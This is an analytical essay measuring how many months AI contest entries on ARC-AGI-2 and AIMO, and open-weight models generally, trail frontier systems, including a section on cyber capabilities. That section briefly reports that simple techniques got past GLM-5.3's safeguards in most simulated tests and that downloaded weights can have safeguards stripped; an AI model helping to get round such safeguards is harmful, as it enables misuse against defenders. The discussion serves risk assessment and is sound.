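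A committed small team would do better than the median entry. The 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in about seven months, or roughly ten each, so many of them probably tried the contest for a few days and left. For AIMO 3, the average score of a good public notebook, 39.3 out of 50, is a more useful estimate of what one competent person could reach. For ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, the scores from third to fifth place (12.64% to 6.53%) are probably better estimates than either the winning score or the median.

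There is still a good argument for using the winner's score. NVARC's notebook ran on the same four L4 chips as everyone else's, and after the contest anyone could download it and run it for about 20 cents a puzzle. From the day NVARC published, a small team could therefore reach 24% by starting from published work. But that score doesn't measure what such a team could have built for itself, because a company paid for the training that made the small model good.

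Small teams can also do better outside the contest, where they can pay for a closed model. On ARC Prize's public leaderboard in 2024, the independent researcher Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, almost the same as the ARChitects' score on the private tasks. The rules let him spend up to $10,000 on API calls, while a contest entry had about $10 of computing. A year later, his refinement system was ahead of NVARC.

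## How many months behind the frontier are the entries?

On the day the 2025 ARC Prize closed, NVARC's 24% was six points above the best laboratory model and five points below Berman's refinement system. Both differences are score gaps, and neither is a length of time. To get a lag in months, choose a score *s* and compare two dates:

*L*(*s*) = *T*C(*s*) − *T*F(*s*)

*T*C(*s*) is the date when a contest-legal entry first scored *s* or higher, and *T*F(*s*) is the date when a frontier system first did. The lag is *T*C(*s*) − *T*F(*s*), which is positive if the entry came later and negative if it came first. The lag can change with *s* even on a single test, so "six months behind" means little without a stated score.

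If the best score rises by *r* points a month and an entry trails it by *G* points, the entry's lag is roughly *G*/*r* months. A large gap can therefore mean a short lag when the best score is rising quickly.

The same lag in months can mean a large or small gap in score, depending on how fast the frontier is improving. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The best score on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or 5.2 points a month, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months, which is a gap of about 36 points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A seven-month lag on that index would be a gap of only about eight points.

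Frontier scores have risen even faster on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose a contest entry had scored 30% on 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The entry would have been almost 33 points behind, but the lag would have been under two months, because Claude Opus 5 first reached 30% in July. When frontier scores rise slowly, a small gap in points can mean a long lag. An entry that scored 84% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 would have been about six points behind Opus 5, but Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached that level five months earlier.

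### ARC-AGI-2: ahead at 24%, then far behind

NVARC's system reached 24.03% by 3 November 2025, when the contest closed. It may have been that good some weeks earlier, but Kaggle scored the private set only once.

Among laboratory models working alone, Gemini 3 Pro appears to have been the first to pass 24%, scoring 31%. Epoch AI dates its release to 18 November 2025. The lag at 24% is therefore minus 15 days, meaning a four-billion-parameter model on contest hardware reached that score first.

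If refinement systems count as frontier systems, NVARC was behind the frontier rather than ahead of it. Berman's system used Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, and had reached about 29% before the contest closed. It therefore passed 24% between Grok 4's release and the contest's close, so NVARC was between a few days and just under four months behind.

There is a good case for counting Berman's system, because it showed that Grok 4 could already solve these puzzles with the right program around it, and xAI could have written that program. Leaving it out makes sense for measuring what the laboratories' models did without outside help. Even then, minus 15 days understates the lag, because Google must have had Gemini 3 Pro working before releasing it.

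Noise in NVARC's score affects the estimated lag less than the choice of comparison model does. If luck had added six points and the system's true score were 18%, the comparison would be with GPT-5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to 7 October 2025, and the lag would be 27 days.

The 2024 contest went much the same way, with the ARChitects two weeks ahead of o3. In both years a specialised entry briefly led the laboratories' own models, which then overtook it by a wide margin.

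At higher scores the lag is much longer. The table leaves out refinement systems and uses model release dates for the frontier.

| Score on ARC-AGI-2 | First laboratory model to reach it | First known contest entry | Lag by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.03% | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | NVARC, 3 November 2025 | −15 days |
| 31.53% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | Case and Danger, during the 2026 contest | At most ten and a half months |
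| 37.6% | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | None published | More than ten months, still growing |
| 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | None published | More than seven months, still growing |

The 2026 contest is still open, and a team may have passed 37.6% without describing its system, so the last two rows could change when ARC Prize announces the results. Both lags are still growing, and the one at 84.6% is shorter so far only because the frontier reached that score later.

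Open-weight models outside the contest did better. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 61.4%, a level that laboratory models first passed in February 2026. If the 0731 in its name means 31 July, it reached that level five to six months after them. The contest entries lag by longer, and at a much lower score.

### AIMO 2: a lag that nobody has finished measuring

OpenAI's o3-preview and the AIMO 2 entries answered the same 50 problems, which avoids one difficulty of the ARC comparison. At its lowest setting, o3-preview scored 43 in March 2025, while the best entry allowed under the contest rules scored 34.

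The direct evidence shows only that the lag at 43 out of 50 was longer than a few weeks, because it ends when AIMO 2 closed in the spring of 2025. The AIMO 3 entries faced new problems, and nobody appears to have published a run of a later contest-legal model on the old ones. The evidence therefore doesn't support a lag of more than 18 months, which is the figure we would get by counting from March 2025 to today. On ARC-AGI-2, the lag can still be measured because teams are still submitting entries to the same version of the test.

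Indirect evidence suggests that the lag at a score of 43 was probably between five and 13 months. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, five months after the o3-preview test. Nitarach's entry built on that model averaged 39.3 on the harder AIMO 3 problems, so it might have reached 43 on the older set. By April 2026, 13 months after the test, the best AIMO 3 score was about 46, and a system that solves 46 of the harder problems would very probably solve 43 of the easier ones.

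That range depends on what "contest-legal" means, because gpt-oss-120b might not have finished 50 problems in time on AIMO 2's slower chips. The starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI had a preliminary o3 in December 2024, and if that version could already solve 43 of the problems, the lag is up to three months longer.

The organisers could settle most of this cheaply, since Nitarach's system needs one H100 for five hours, or about $15 at $3 an hour. They would also need to be sure that the old problems were not in the model's training data.

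### What distorts a contest lag

Contest calendars add delay. If a team could first reach some score at a random moment in the year, but the public learns of it only when an annual contest closes, the recorded date would be six months late on average and almost a year late at worst. That is as long as many estimates of the lag itself. Live leaderboards help, but outsiders often cannot tell what kind of system earned a score until the team publishes its method.

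Model cut-off dates can also lengthen the lag. The AIMO 1 cut-off could add up to four months, so part of any fall in the lag since 2024 comes from later contests having looser rules.

Measuring the lag requires testing open-weight entries and frontier systems on the same problems, so scores cannot be compared across a change of test, such as AIMO 3's move to harder problems. The AIMO organisers have published only one test that compares entries with a laboratory's system on the same problems.

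The lag is less informative near the top of the scale, where scores saturate and *T*F stays fixed however far the laboratories advance. If a contest entry matched Opus 5's 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 next year, the lag would correctly measure the delay in reaching that level of puzzle-solving, but it would be a poor guide to the gap between the two systems by then.

Luck also affects these dates, because *T*C and *T*F record the first success. When a contest receives thousands of entries, some weaker systems will pass a threshold early by chance, at least on the live leaderboard. A laboratory model that ARC Prize tests once or twice has fewer chances to do so. On benchmarks where testers run many closed models and few open ones, the closed group has more chances of an early lucky pass.

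Leaving out unfinished lags makes the average too short. An average of only the completed ARC-AGI-2 lags would include NVARC's minus 15 days but omit the unfinished lag of more than ten months at 37.6%. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 forum post about WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, describes another unfinished lag. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on those tasks, and eleven months after o1-preview, they had still not caught up with the advance it brought.

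### Estimates for open-weight models in general

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones more often than they have measured the lag of contest entries. Their estimates for open-weight models range from three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from differences in method.

In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores on its capabilities index from January 2023 onwards. The average horizontal distance between the two lines was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, though the headline figure was three. The average score gap was seven points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot. For example, Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

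In its May 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for January to May of that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. The average score gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

The average lag Epoch AI found was four months under the "not significantly better" rule, but six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher central estimate. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, had an index score of 151.6, against 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, a model five months older. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two could count as tied under the looser rule, but Kimi K2.6 had not yet caught up under the stricter one.

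Six months is the closer match to *L*(*s*), which depends on when a system actually reached a score. It also fits the slope of the index better, since an eight-point gap on a frontier that rises 14 points a year is about seven months.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same formula as *L*(*s*) but finds a shorter lag. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The 3.4 months is the delay at a score of 51 and does not indicate how long open-weight models will need to reach 60.

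All three estimates rely heavily on public benchmarks, whose questions model makers can see. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers tune harder for the public ones. A 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost half.

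That analysis set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the lag between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. It dated each lag to when the open-weight model crossed, because the length of the lag isn't known until then. The smallest lags came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and they have grown since.

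The private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server lowers the score. Possible leaks from ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks could also make closed models look stronger. But the public and private benchmarks showed the same trend over time, even though they shared no tests.

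Contest problems are hidden from entrants, so the private figure is the more natural comparison for an AIMO or ARC entry. The range of eight to ten months also falls within the rough guess of five to 13 months for AIMO 2.

### Cyber capabilities

Governments have paid most attention to the lag in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

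The two ends of the new range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI allowed five attempts at each task. The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this test less weight because there are only a few simulated networks.

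AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so a determined attacker might get somewhat better results from them than AISI did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a broadly similar conclusion in a separate assessment. It found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed US models.

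In October 2026, Barry measured GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. It scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The lag had not necessarily grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. But a longer lag would be unsurprising after the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI had warned that its July figure could not predict how soon open-weight models would match that jump.

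### Models that fit on one graphics card

The general estimates use the best open-weight model of any size, which a contest entrant usually cannot run. The published estimate closest to a contest's compute cap covers models that fit on a single gaming GPU. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI first worked out how large a model each card could hold. With four-bit weights, a parameter takes about 0.54 bytes. The card also needs about 6.6 gigabytes for the model's working memory and two for other software. That allows about 27 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models under the limit, another to the best models of any kind, and measured the distance between them on four scales:

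| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

The three shorter figures are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index included both of the academic tests. The longest figure comes from the only measure in which people choose between answers to their own questions. Epoch AI cautions that makers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag in test scores.

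Contest machines have more memory than a gaming card, so they can run larger models. Epoch AI's formula gives a ceiling of about 130 billion parameters for the 80 GB H100 in AIMO 3, and most of the well-documented entries used gpt-oss-120b, which is just under that. On memory alone, the contest lag should fall between the estimates for one gaming card and those for open-weight models of any size, but the limit on running time lengthens it.

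The estimate is also more than a year old, and the frontier has advanced a lot since then. Epoch AI's collection of work on open-weight models contains no newer figure for consumer hardware.

gpt-oss-120b gives a more recent check on the effect of the cap. Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists it at 140.8, a level the closed frontier passed with o1 in December 2024. The model was therefore about seven and a half months behind when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and 16 months behind by April 2026, when Nitarach wrote up the AIMO 3 results. Better open-weight models existed by then, but the strongest were too large for the contest machine.

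The rating for gpt-oss-120b is uncertain, with a range of 135.3 to 148.0, and the top of that range would put it above o3. The rating also measures general ability, and the model may be better at mathematics than its rating implies. Still, the 16-month lag shows how far an entry can fall behind when the best model that fits stays the same for most of a contest.

### Using a lag to plan

People who defend computer systems use these estimates to judge how long they have to prepare. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, they have until an open-weight model matches it to fix the systems that ability threatens. AISI calls this preparation time. After that, anybody can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

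In 2026, Anthropic tried to use this interval by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 ended that head start about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but five months is close to the independent estimates.

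Planners should use the short end of the estimated lag, because a late repair is usually far worse than an early one. If the lag is four to seven months, a hospital replacing a vulnerable system should plan for four. A hospital that needs three months would have one to four months to spare, while one that needs six could finish anywhere from a month early to two months late.

Contest results are a poor source for such deadlines because attackers can rent more computing power than contests allow. On ARC-AGI-2, the best published contest entry is still below 37.6% more than ten months after a laboratory model reached that score, while an open-weight model without the compute cap passed 60% in five to six months. Puzzles are a poor stand-in for hacking, but anyone who treated the contest lag as preparation time would greatly overestimate how long they had.

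The published lags also measure how long open-weight models took to match older closed ones, whereas a defender wants to know how soon they will match today's. A laboratory may have a model for weeks or months before telling anyone. Outsiders then have less time to prepare than the full gap between the first system and its open-weight equivalent, unless the laboratory gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did.

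An ability becomes "widely held" in stages, depending on the hardware people can use. A large open-weight model needs expensive servers, but they can be rented, and the running cost is modest. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. Criminal groups and companies with some money could therefore have the ability within the four to seven months that AISI measured. For people with only a gaming computer, the 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months is still the best available.

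## Does the gap measure diffusion lag or the limits set by the rules?

A contest lag is the time between a frontier system's first success and a contest entry's, whatever caused the delay. Teams may be waiting for a good enough model to be released for download during some of those months, and fitting that model into a notebook with one or a few GPUs during others. The wait matters much more for measuring how fast capability spreads, because people outside a contest can rent a bigger machine.

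### Splitting the gap into three parts

The cap restricts which model a team can enter, and it also restricts how long that model can run. To separate these effects, let *E* be the score of a team's own entry when it runs without the cap. The gap between the frontier system (*F*) and the contest-legal entry (*C*) then has three parts, with *U* again the score of the uncapped open-weight run:

*F* − *C* = (*F* − *U*) + (*U* − *E*) + (*E* − *C*)

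Here *F* − *U* comes from better models that laboratories keep private. *U* − *E* compares the best open-weight model with what the team entered, so it reflects both the cap on model size and the team's own work. *E* − *C* is the score the entry loses because its running time is limited.

In AIMO 2, NemoSkills solved 33 problems within the contest limits and o3-preview solved 47 at its highest setting, a gap of 14. Rerunning the NemoSkills entry on eight H100s raised its score by two. The remaining gap of 12 reflects both the lead of private models over open-weight ones and the choice to compare o3-preview with this entry rather than with the best open-weight model of early 2025. The split is unknown because nobody appears to have published that model's results on these problems.

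Two problems understates the cap's effect, because the rerun kept the team's choices to use a 14-billion-parameter model and to leave out GenSelect, its method for choosing among candidate solutions.

Results on other problems give a rough idea of how much the decisions lowered the score. Moshkov and colleagues tested their models on 256 problems from two American competitions and on 975 harder mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. The table shows the share each system got right with 64 attempts per problem. The competition column combines figures that the paper gives separately.

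| System | Competition problems | Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model from the winning notebook | 68.4% | 6.5% |
| Final 14B model | 73.4% | 11.5% |
| Final 32B model | 74.2% | 12.5% |
| Final 32B model with GenSelect | 76.6% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.1% | 11.4% |

The team's best system beat its contest model by about eight percentage points on the competition problems, or four problems out of 50. If that carried over to AIMO 2, two problems of the 14-problem gap would be due to running time, four to the model and method, and eight to private models. This is a rough estimate, since scores on a 50-problem test vary by about three problems by chance and the AIMO problems were harder.

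Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters added less than a point, so model size mattered little here. More of the difference came from training that the team had not finished in time. Near the end of the contest it had a much better version of its model but never got a high score with it, partly because it had only one submission a day and the scores were noisy, which made it hard to tell what was going wrong.

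DeepSeek-R1 did worse on the competition problems than the much smaller model distilled from it, probably because the smaller model could run Python. On the harder questions, the two scored almost the same. Neither result suggests that an open-weight model of the time would have scored close to 47 without the contest's limits, so most of the AIMO 2 gap probably came from better private models.

### ARC-AGI-2 in late 2026

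On ARC-AGI-2 in the summer of 2026, the rules seemed to explain about half of the gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, running without the contest's limits, scored almost midway between Case and Danger's entry and Claude Opus 5. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, November 2026) reports a much better entry, scoring 56.67% on the same semi-private tasks within the contest's limit of four L4 GPUs for twelve hours.

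That puts a contest-legal system about 34 points behind Opus 5's 90.4%. With DeepSeek's model as the dividing point, 29 of those points come from private models and five from the rules and the entry. The share the rules could explain fell from a half to a seventh within months, although the cap stayed the same. Newer models may have moved the other two scores since July. The result also ends one of the unfinished lags, because a contest-legal system passed Claude Opus 4.5's 37.6% within about a year of that model's release.

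The two researchers, based in Hanoi, began with a score of 26.81 from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight reasoning model. ARC Prize had measured the same model at 42.36 without a time limit, so the limit apparently lowered the score by more than 15 points. Four L4s generate about 490 tokens a second with this model, or 21 million in the twelve hours allowed. The 240 hidden tasks contain roughly 340 test grids, which leaves 62,000 tokens for each, enough for one long attempt but not two.

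Nguyen and Trinh therefore scheduled a long first attempt at every grid before any second attempt. They set the serving software to cut off the model's thinking at a fixed length, so it always had to answer. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program for the rule, and the system ran the program on the example pairs to check it. The score rose to 44.03, about the level of the base model without a time limit. They also fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but they credit most of the gain to the procedure.

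Time limits may still matter for this model, because the better procedure would probably raise the uncapped score too, and nobody has measured by how much.

The 56.67% came from a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Only six billion of the 125 billion parameters process any one token, so the model is fast for its size, but all of them take up memory. The researchers deleted the least important experts, cutting the number per layer from 512 to 296. This and other savings left room for 3.6 times as much working memory. A memory cap therefore limits model size less strictly than it seems to, and how strictly depends on the team's skill.

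### Changing the prompt and changing the model

Nitarach's study of AIMO 3 is the most direct test of what raises a score when the cap is fixed. The hypothesis was that eight attempts with the same prompt may contain the same mistakes, so a vote should improve if some attempts follow different instructions, such as starting with small cases, working backwards from the answer, or classifying the problem first. The table shows the scores, each from one run unless the row says otherwise. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word.

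| Version of the system | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| Five attempts on the original prompt, three on others | 40 |
| Three on the original prompt, five on others | 40 |
| Two on each of the four prompts | 38 |
| All eight on small cases | 37 |
| All eight working backwards | 39 |
| All eight classifying first | 36 |
| All eight writing code first | 41, 38 and 34 (three runs) |
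| All eight writing equations before code | 39 |
| Temperature 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 | 38, 40 and 37 |
| Two on each prompt, temperature 0.5 | 36 |
| Three attempts with a more elaborate prompt | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 31.0 (mean of three runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 |

Mixing prompts did not help. Writing code first looked promising with a score of 41, but scored 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. According to the study's summary, prompt changes move the score by about two points either way, while using the smaller model lowers it by eight points.

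The summary is a little too simple. The paper mentions 23 experiments, but its main table lists 15 runs of a modified gpt-oss-120b system, and six of those scored more than two points below the average. Most changes had only one run. The unchanged system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a one-point difference could easily go unnoticed. Detecting it would take about two dozen runs of each version, and the contest allowed this entrant 42 submissions in total. The evidence rules out a large gain from any of these prompts, but not small ones.

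The difference between the two models is much clearer. The best gpt-oss-20b run scored 35, beating only one of the 21 gpt-oss-120b runs. Extra attempts did not make up for the weaker model, because 32 attempts had to share the time that eight had before. Nitarach estimates that the chance of a correct answer on each attempt fell from 61% to 52%.

This supports the view that contest scores track diffusion. Contestants can tune prompts and voting rules at any time, but doing so seems to raise scores only a little. Scores rise mainly when a laboratory releases a stronger model that can run on the contest machine, as happened with gpt-oss-120b in AIMO 3.

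The same experiment can also support the opposite view. OpenAI released both gpt-oss models on the same day, so the eight-point difference between them comes from the memory needed to run the larger one, not from a delay in release. On a contest machine too small for the larger model, this entry would have scored about 31, and the gap to the frontier would have looked eight problems wider even though the public could download the same models.

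Newer models did not always score higher, either. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in 2026 and scored 23 in the same study. That score may reflect the notebook more than the model, because Nitarach had built the system around gpt-oss-120b and submitted the Qwen version only once. Qwen3.8-27B's first score on ARC-AGI-2 was 17 points lower than its later one, so a contestant who tries a new model for a day may learn little about what it can do.

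### Models trained from scratch

Frontier models contributed almost nothing to some gains on ARC puzzles. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which won the first-place paper award in the 2025 ARC Prize, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. This two-layer network has seven million parameters and is trained only on puzzle data. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the draft and the current notes, then rewrites the draft, and it can repeat this cycle up to 16 times.

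This network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified version of the network reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

People with small budgets have done much the same. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU. It also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

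The best of these results comes from Cognizant, an IT services company. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters, built to support a different experiment that did not work well. Its vocabulary has 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four for the structure of the grids. Each cell also carries its row, column and grid number, so the model keeps the two-dimensional layout when it reads a puzzle as a string of symbols. Training it to predict four symbols ahead instead of one raised its score on ARC-AGI-1's public set from about 70% to about 76%.

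Training and answering took a little over four hours on one H100, which costs about $13 at $3 an hour. On ARC-AGI-2, one model scored about 17%, and eight models together scored about 22%. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on a different set of tasks. If the results are comparable, a company could nearly have matched the winning score without using anyone else's trained model.

These are Cognizant's own figures, and they come from public tasks. The model did not train on the test answers, but its designers could have used the public scores to choose among versions. Versions chosen that way tend to do worse on hidden tasks.

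Part of small models' performance also comes from voting. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the network's accuracy depends on answering many altered copies of each puzzle and on a separate learned label for each puzzle. The network takes 32 milliseconds per answer, while an eight-billion-parameter Llama model takes more than four seconds, so the network can vote over far more answers in the same time. The Llama model solved only about 2% of the puzzles, but it had only simple fine-tuning. The ARChitects got 53.5% from a model of the same size in 2024.

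These systems weaken the case that the gap measures diffusion lag, because a contest score can rise when only published ideas have spread from the frontier. But so far they score only about 22% on ARC-AGI-2, while entries that start from a large open-weight model score above 56%. No comparable system seems to have appeared for the AIMO contests, where a model has to understand a problem in English before it can solve it.

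### How capability reaches a notebook

The quickest way for new capability to reach contestants is an open release, which gives them a model they could never have paid to train. But this depends on which models, and what sizes, a few companies choose to publish. A laboratory that releases only models too large for one H100 helps the public a great deal but does almost nothing to raise AIMO scores.

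Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, partly avoids that problem because the cap does not apply to training. Moshkov and colleagues compare their final 14-billion-parameter model with its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. With one attempt per problem and no Python, the student solved 76.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and the teacher 79.1%. On the 2025 problems, the figures were 63.0% and 64.3%. The student fell further behind in relative terms on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 7.5% against the teacher's 10.5%.

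The quality of the teaching data also matters. DeepSeek's own 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 26.8% of the 2024 problems, while NVIDIA's model of the same size solved 61.6%. Weak early copies of a strong model can therefore make diffusion look slower than it is until someone prepares better data.

It is harder to tell how much contestants gain from closed models, as Numina did from GPT-4, because published training sets seldom show what the same entry would have scored without those models.

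Published methods spread mostly among contestants. ARC Prize reports that every winning solution from 2025 is open source, and NVARC, Case and Danger, and Nguyen and Trinh all built on earlier entries. The laboratories publish less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. They expect unpublished advances to spread through leaks, employees changing jobs and independent discovery. A contest score that rises because teams copy each other is therefore poor evidence of how fast ideas leave the laboratories.

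Cheaper computing helps everyone, including the laboratories. Pilz and colleagues report that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues use these trends to build a simple model, *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on training a system and *p* is its performance. As chips and algorithms improve, *f* rises. The spending needed to reach a given performance therefore falls, which they call the access effect, and the performance achieved with a given amount of spending rises, which they call the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in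 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

A contest cap limits spending on answers rather than on training, but the same distinction applies. The cap holds *i* fixed, so successive winning scores under one cap show the performance effect at a small budget. For example, ARC-AGI-2 allowed the same four L4s and twelve hours in 2025 and 2026. Nguyen and Trinh got a mean of 28.96 from NVARC's released model and 56.67 from their best system, a gain of almost 28 points.

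The access effect appears in the price of a given score, which fell by a factor of about ten in a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in late 2025 at $2.20 a task. A year later, the contest-legal version of Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03% at about 21 cents a task in hardware, based on ARC Prize's valuation of a run at $50.

Neither effect measures the distance to the frontier, because a rise in *f* also helps the biggest spender. Over roughly the year in which the best score under the cap doubled, the frontier score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 18% to 90.4%, and contest entries went from slightly ahead of the best laboratory model to 34 points behind it. Someone who saw only the winning scores rise might wrongly think the public was catching up.

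Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to stay ahead unless performance reaches a ceiling, where the leaders can't improve further but everyone else can keep catching up. A benchmark has an artificial ceiling at 100%. Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and open models have come close to the leaders there partly because the test has no harder puzzles left.

The basic model of Pilz and colleagues assumes that people use only the systems they train themselves. The small puzzle networks fit that assumption, and Vakde's 67-cent figure is an example of the access effect in its original sense. AIMO entrants do not fit it, because they download models that others paid to train. Pilz and colleagues treat the release of a model's parameters as a separate route that avoids the investment barrier. This is why AIMO scores can jump within weeks of a release, even though the cost of training falls gradually.

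### Evidence that could separate the two readings

Supporters of the diffusion reading can point out that a constant cap cannot explain a rising score. The chips, running time and tasks on ARC-AGI-2 stayed the same for a year. More work on NVARC's 2025 model, including further training on real puzzles, raised its average from 28.96 to 33.06. The two much higher scores came from models released in 2026. In AIMO 3, Sakana AI's team trained gpt-oss-120b further on 32 GPUs without gaining a clear lead over people who used it as released. On this view, teams can affect only the last few points, and the rest of the score depends on the models that laboratories release.

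Those who attribute the gap to the rules can reply that the same model may score very differently under the same cap. Qwen3.8-27B went from 26.81 to 44.03 with no change in public access to it. gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the programming olympiad only with 5,000 attempts per subtask, far more than a contest notebook could make. A gap that depends this much on scheduling and spare memory is a poor measure of how long a capability takes to spread.

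Both arguments are partly right, and Nguyen and Trinh's runs show how they fit together:

| Model | Starting score | Score after further work |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 2025 model, 4B parameters | 28.96 | 33.06 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model | 26.81 | 44.03 |

The new model started below the old one, but further work added 17 points to its score and about four to the old model's. The work differed between the two rows, and some scores come from single runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are unreliable. Still, the pattern suggests that the delay in a contest score consists of a wait for a release that makes higher scores possible under the cap, plus a period of engineering that may take weeks or most of a year.

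The size of the gap on a given day is therefore weak evidence about diffusion. The rise in scores from year to year is better evidence, provided that the cap and the problems have not changed. ARC-AGI-2 meets this condition for 2025 and 2026, but the AIMO contests fail it in every round.

Organisers could use entries they already have to test whether the gap comes from diffusion lag or from the rules. One test would put each new open-weight model that fits the machine into last year's notebook. If diffusion drives the scores, most of the improvement should appear without new ideas from the contestants, although Qwen3.8-27B's poor start suggests that such swaps often won't be enough. A second test would give this year's entries four times the running time and change nothing else. A large gain would mean that the time limit was hiding ability that was already public.

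## Why do prize results bound frontier capability only from below?

A laboratory that wanted NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 could have downloaded the team's notebook and run it. A winning score therefore puts a floor under what the laboratories could achieve on that test, however much of the gap comes from the contest rules. It does not provide a ceiling. The argument has four steps:

1. A team must publish its code and method to win a prize, and in the AIMO contests its model's parameters as well.
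2. A laboratory can run that published system without the compute cap and add its own models.
3. The best score a laboratory could reach on the same test is therefore at least the winner's.
4. Nothing in the winner's score limits how much higher a laboratory could go, because the strongest systems do not enter the contest and may not even be public.

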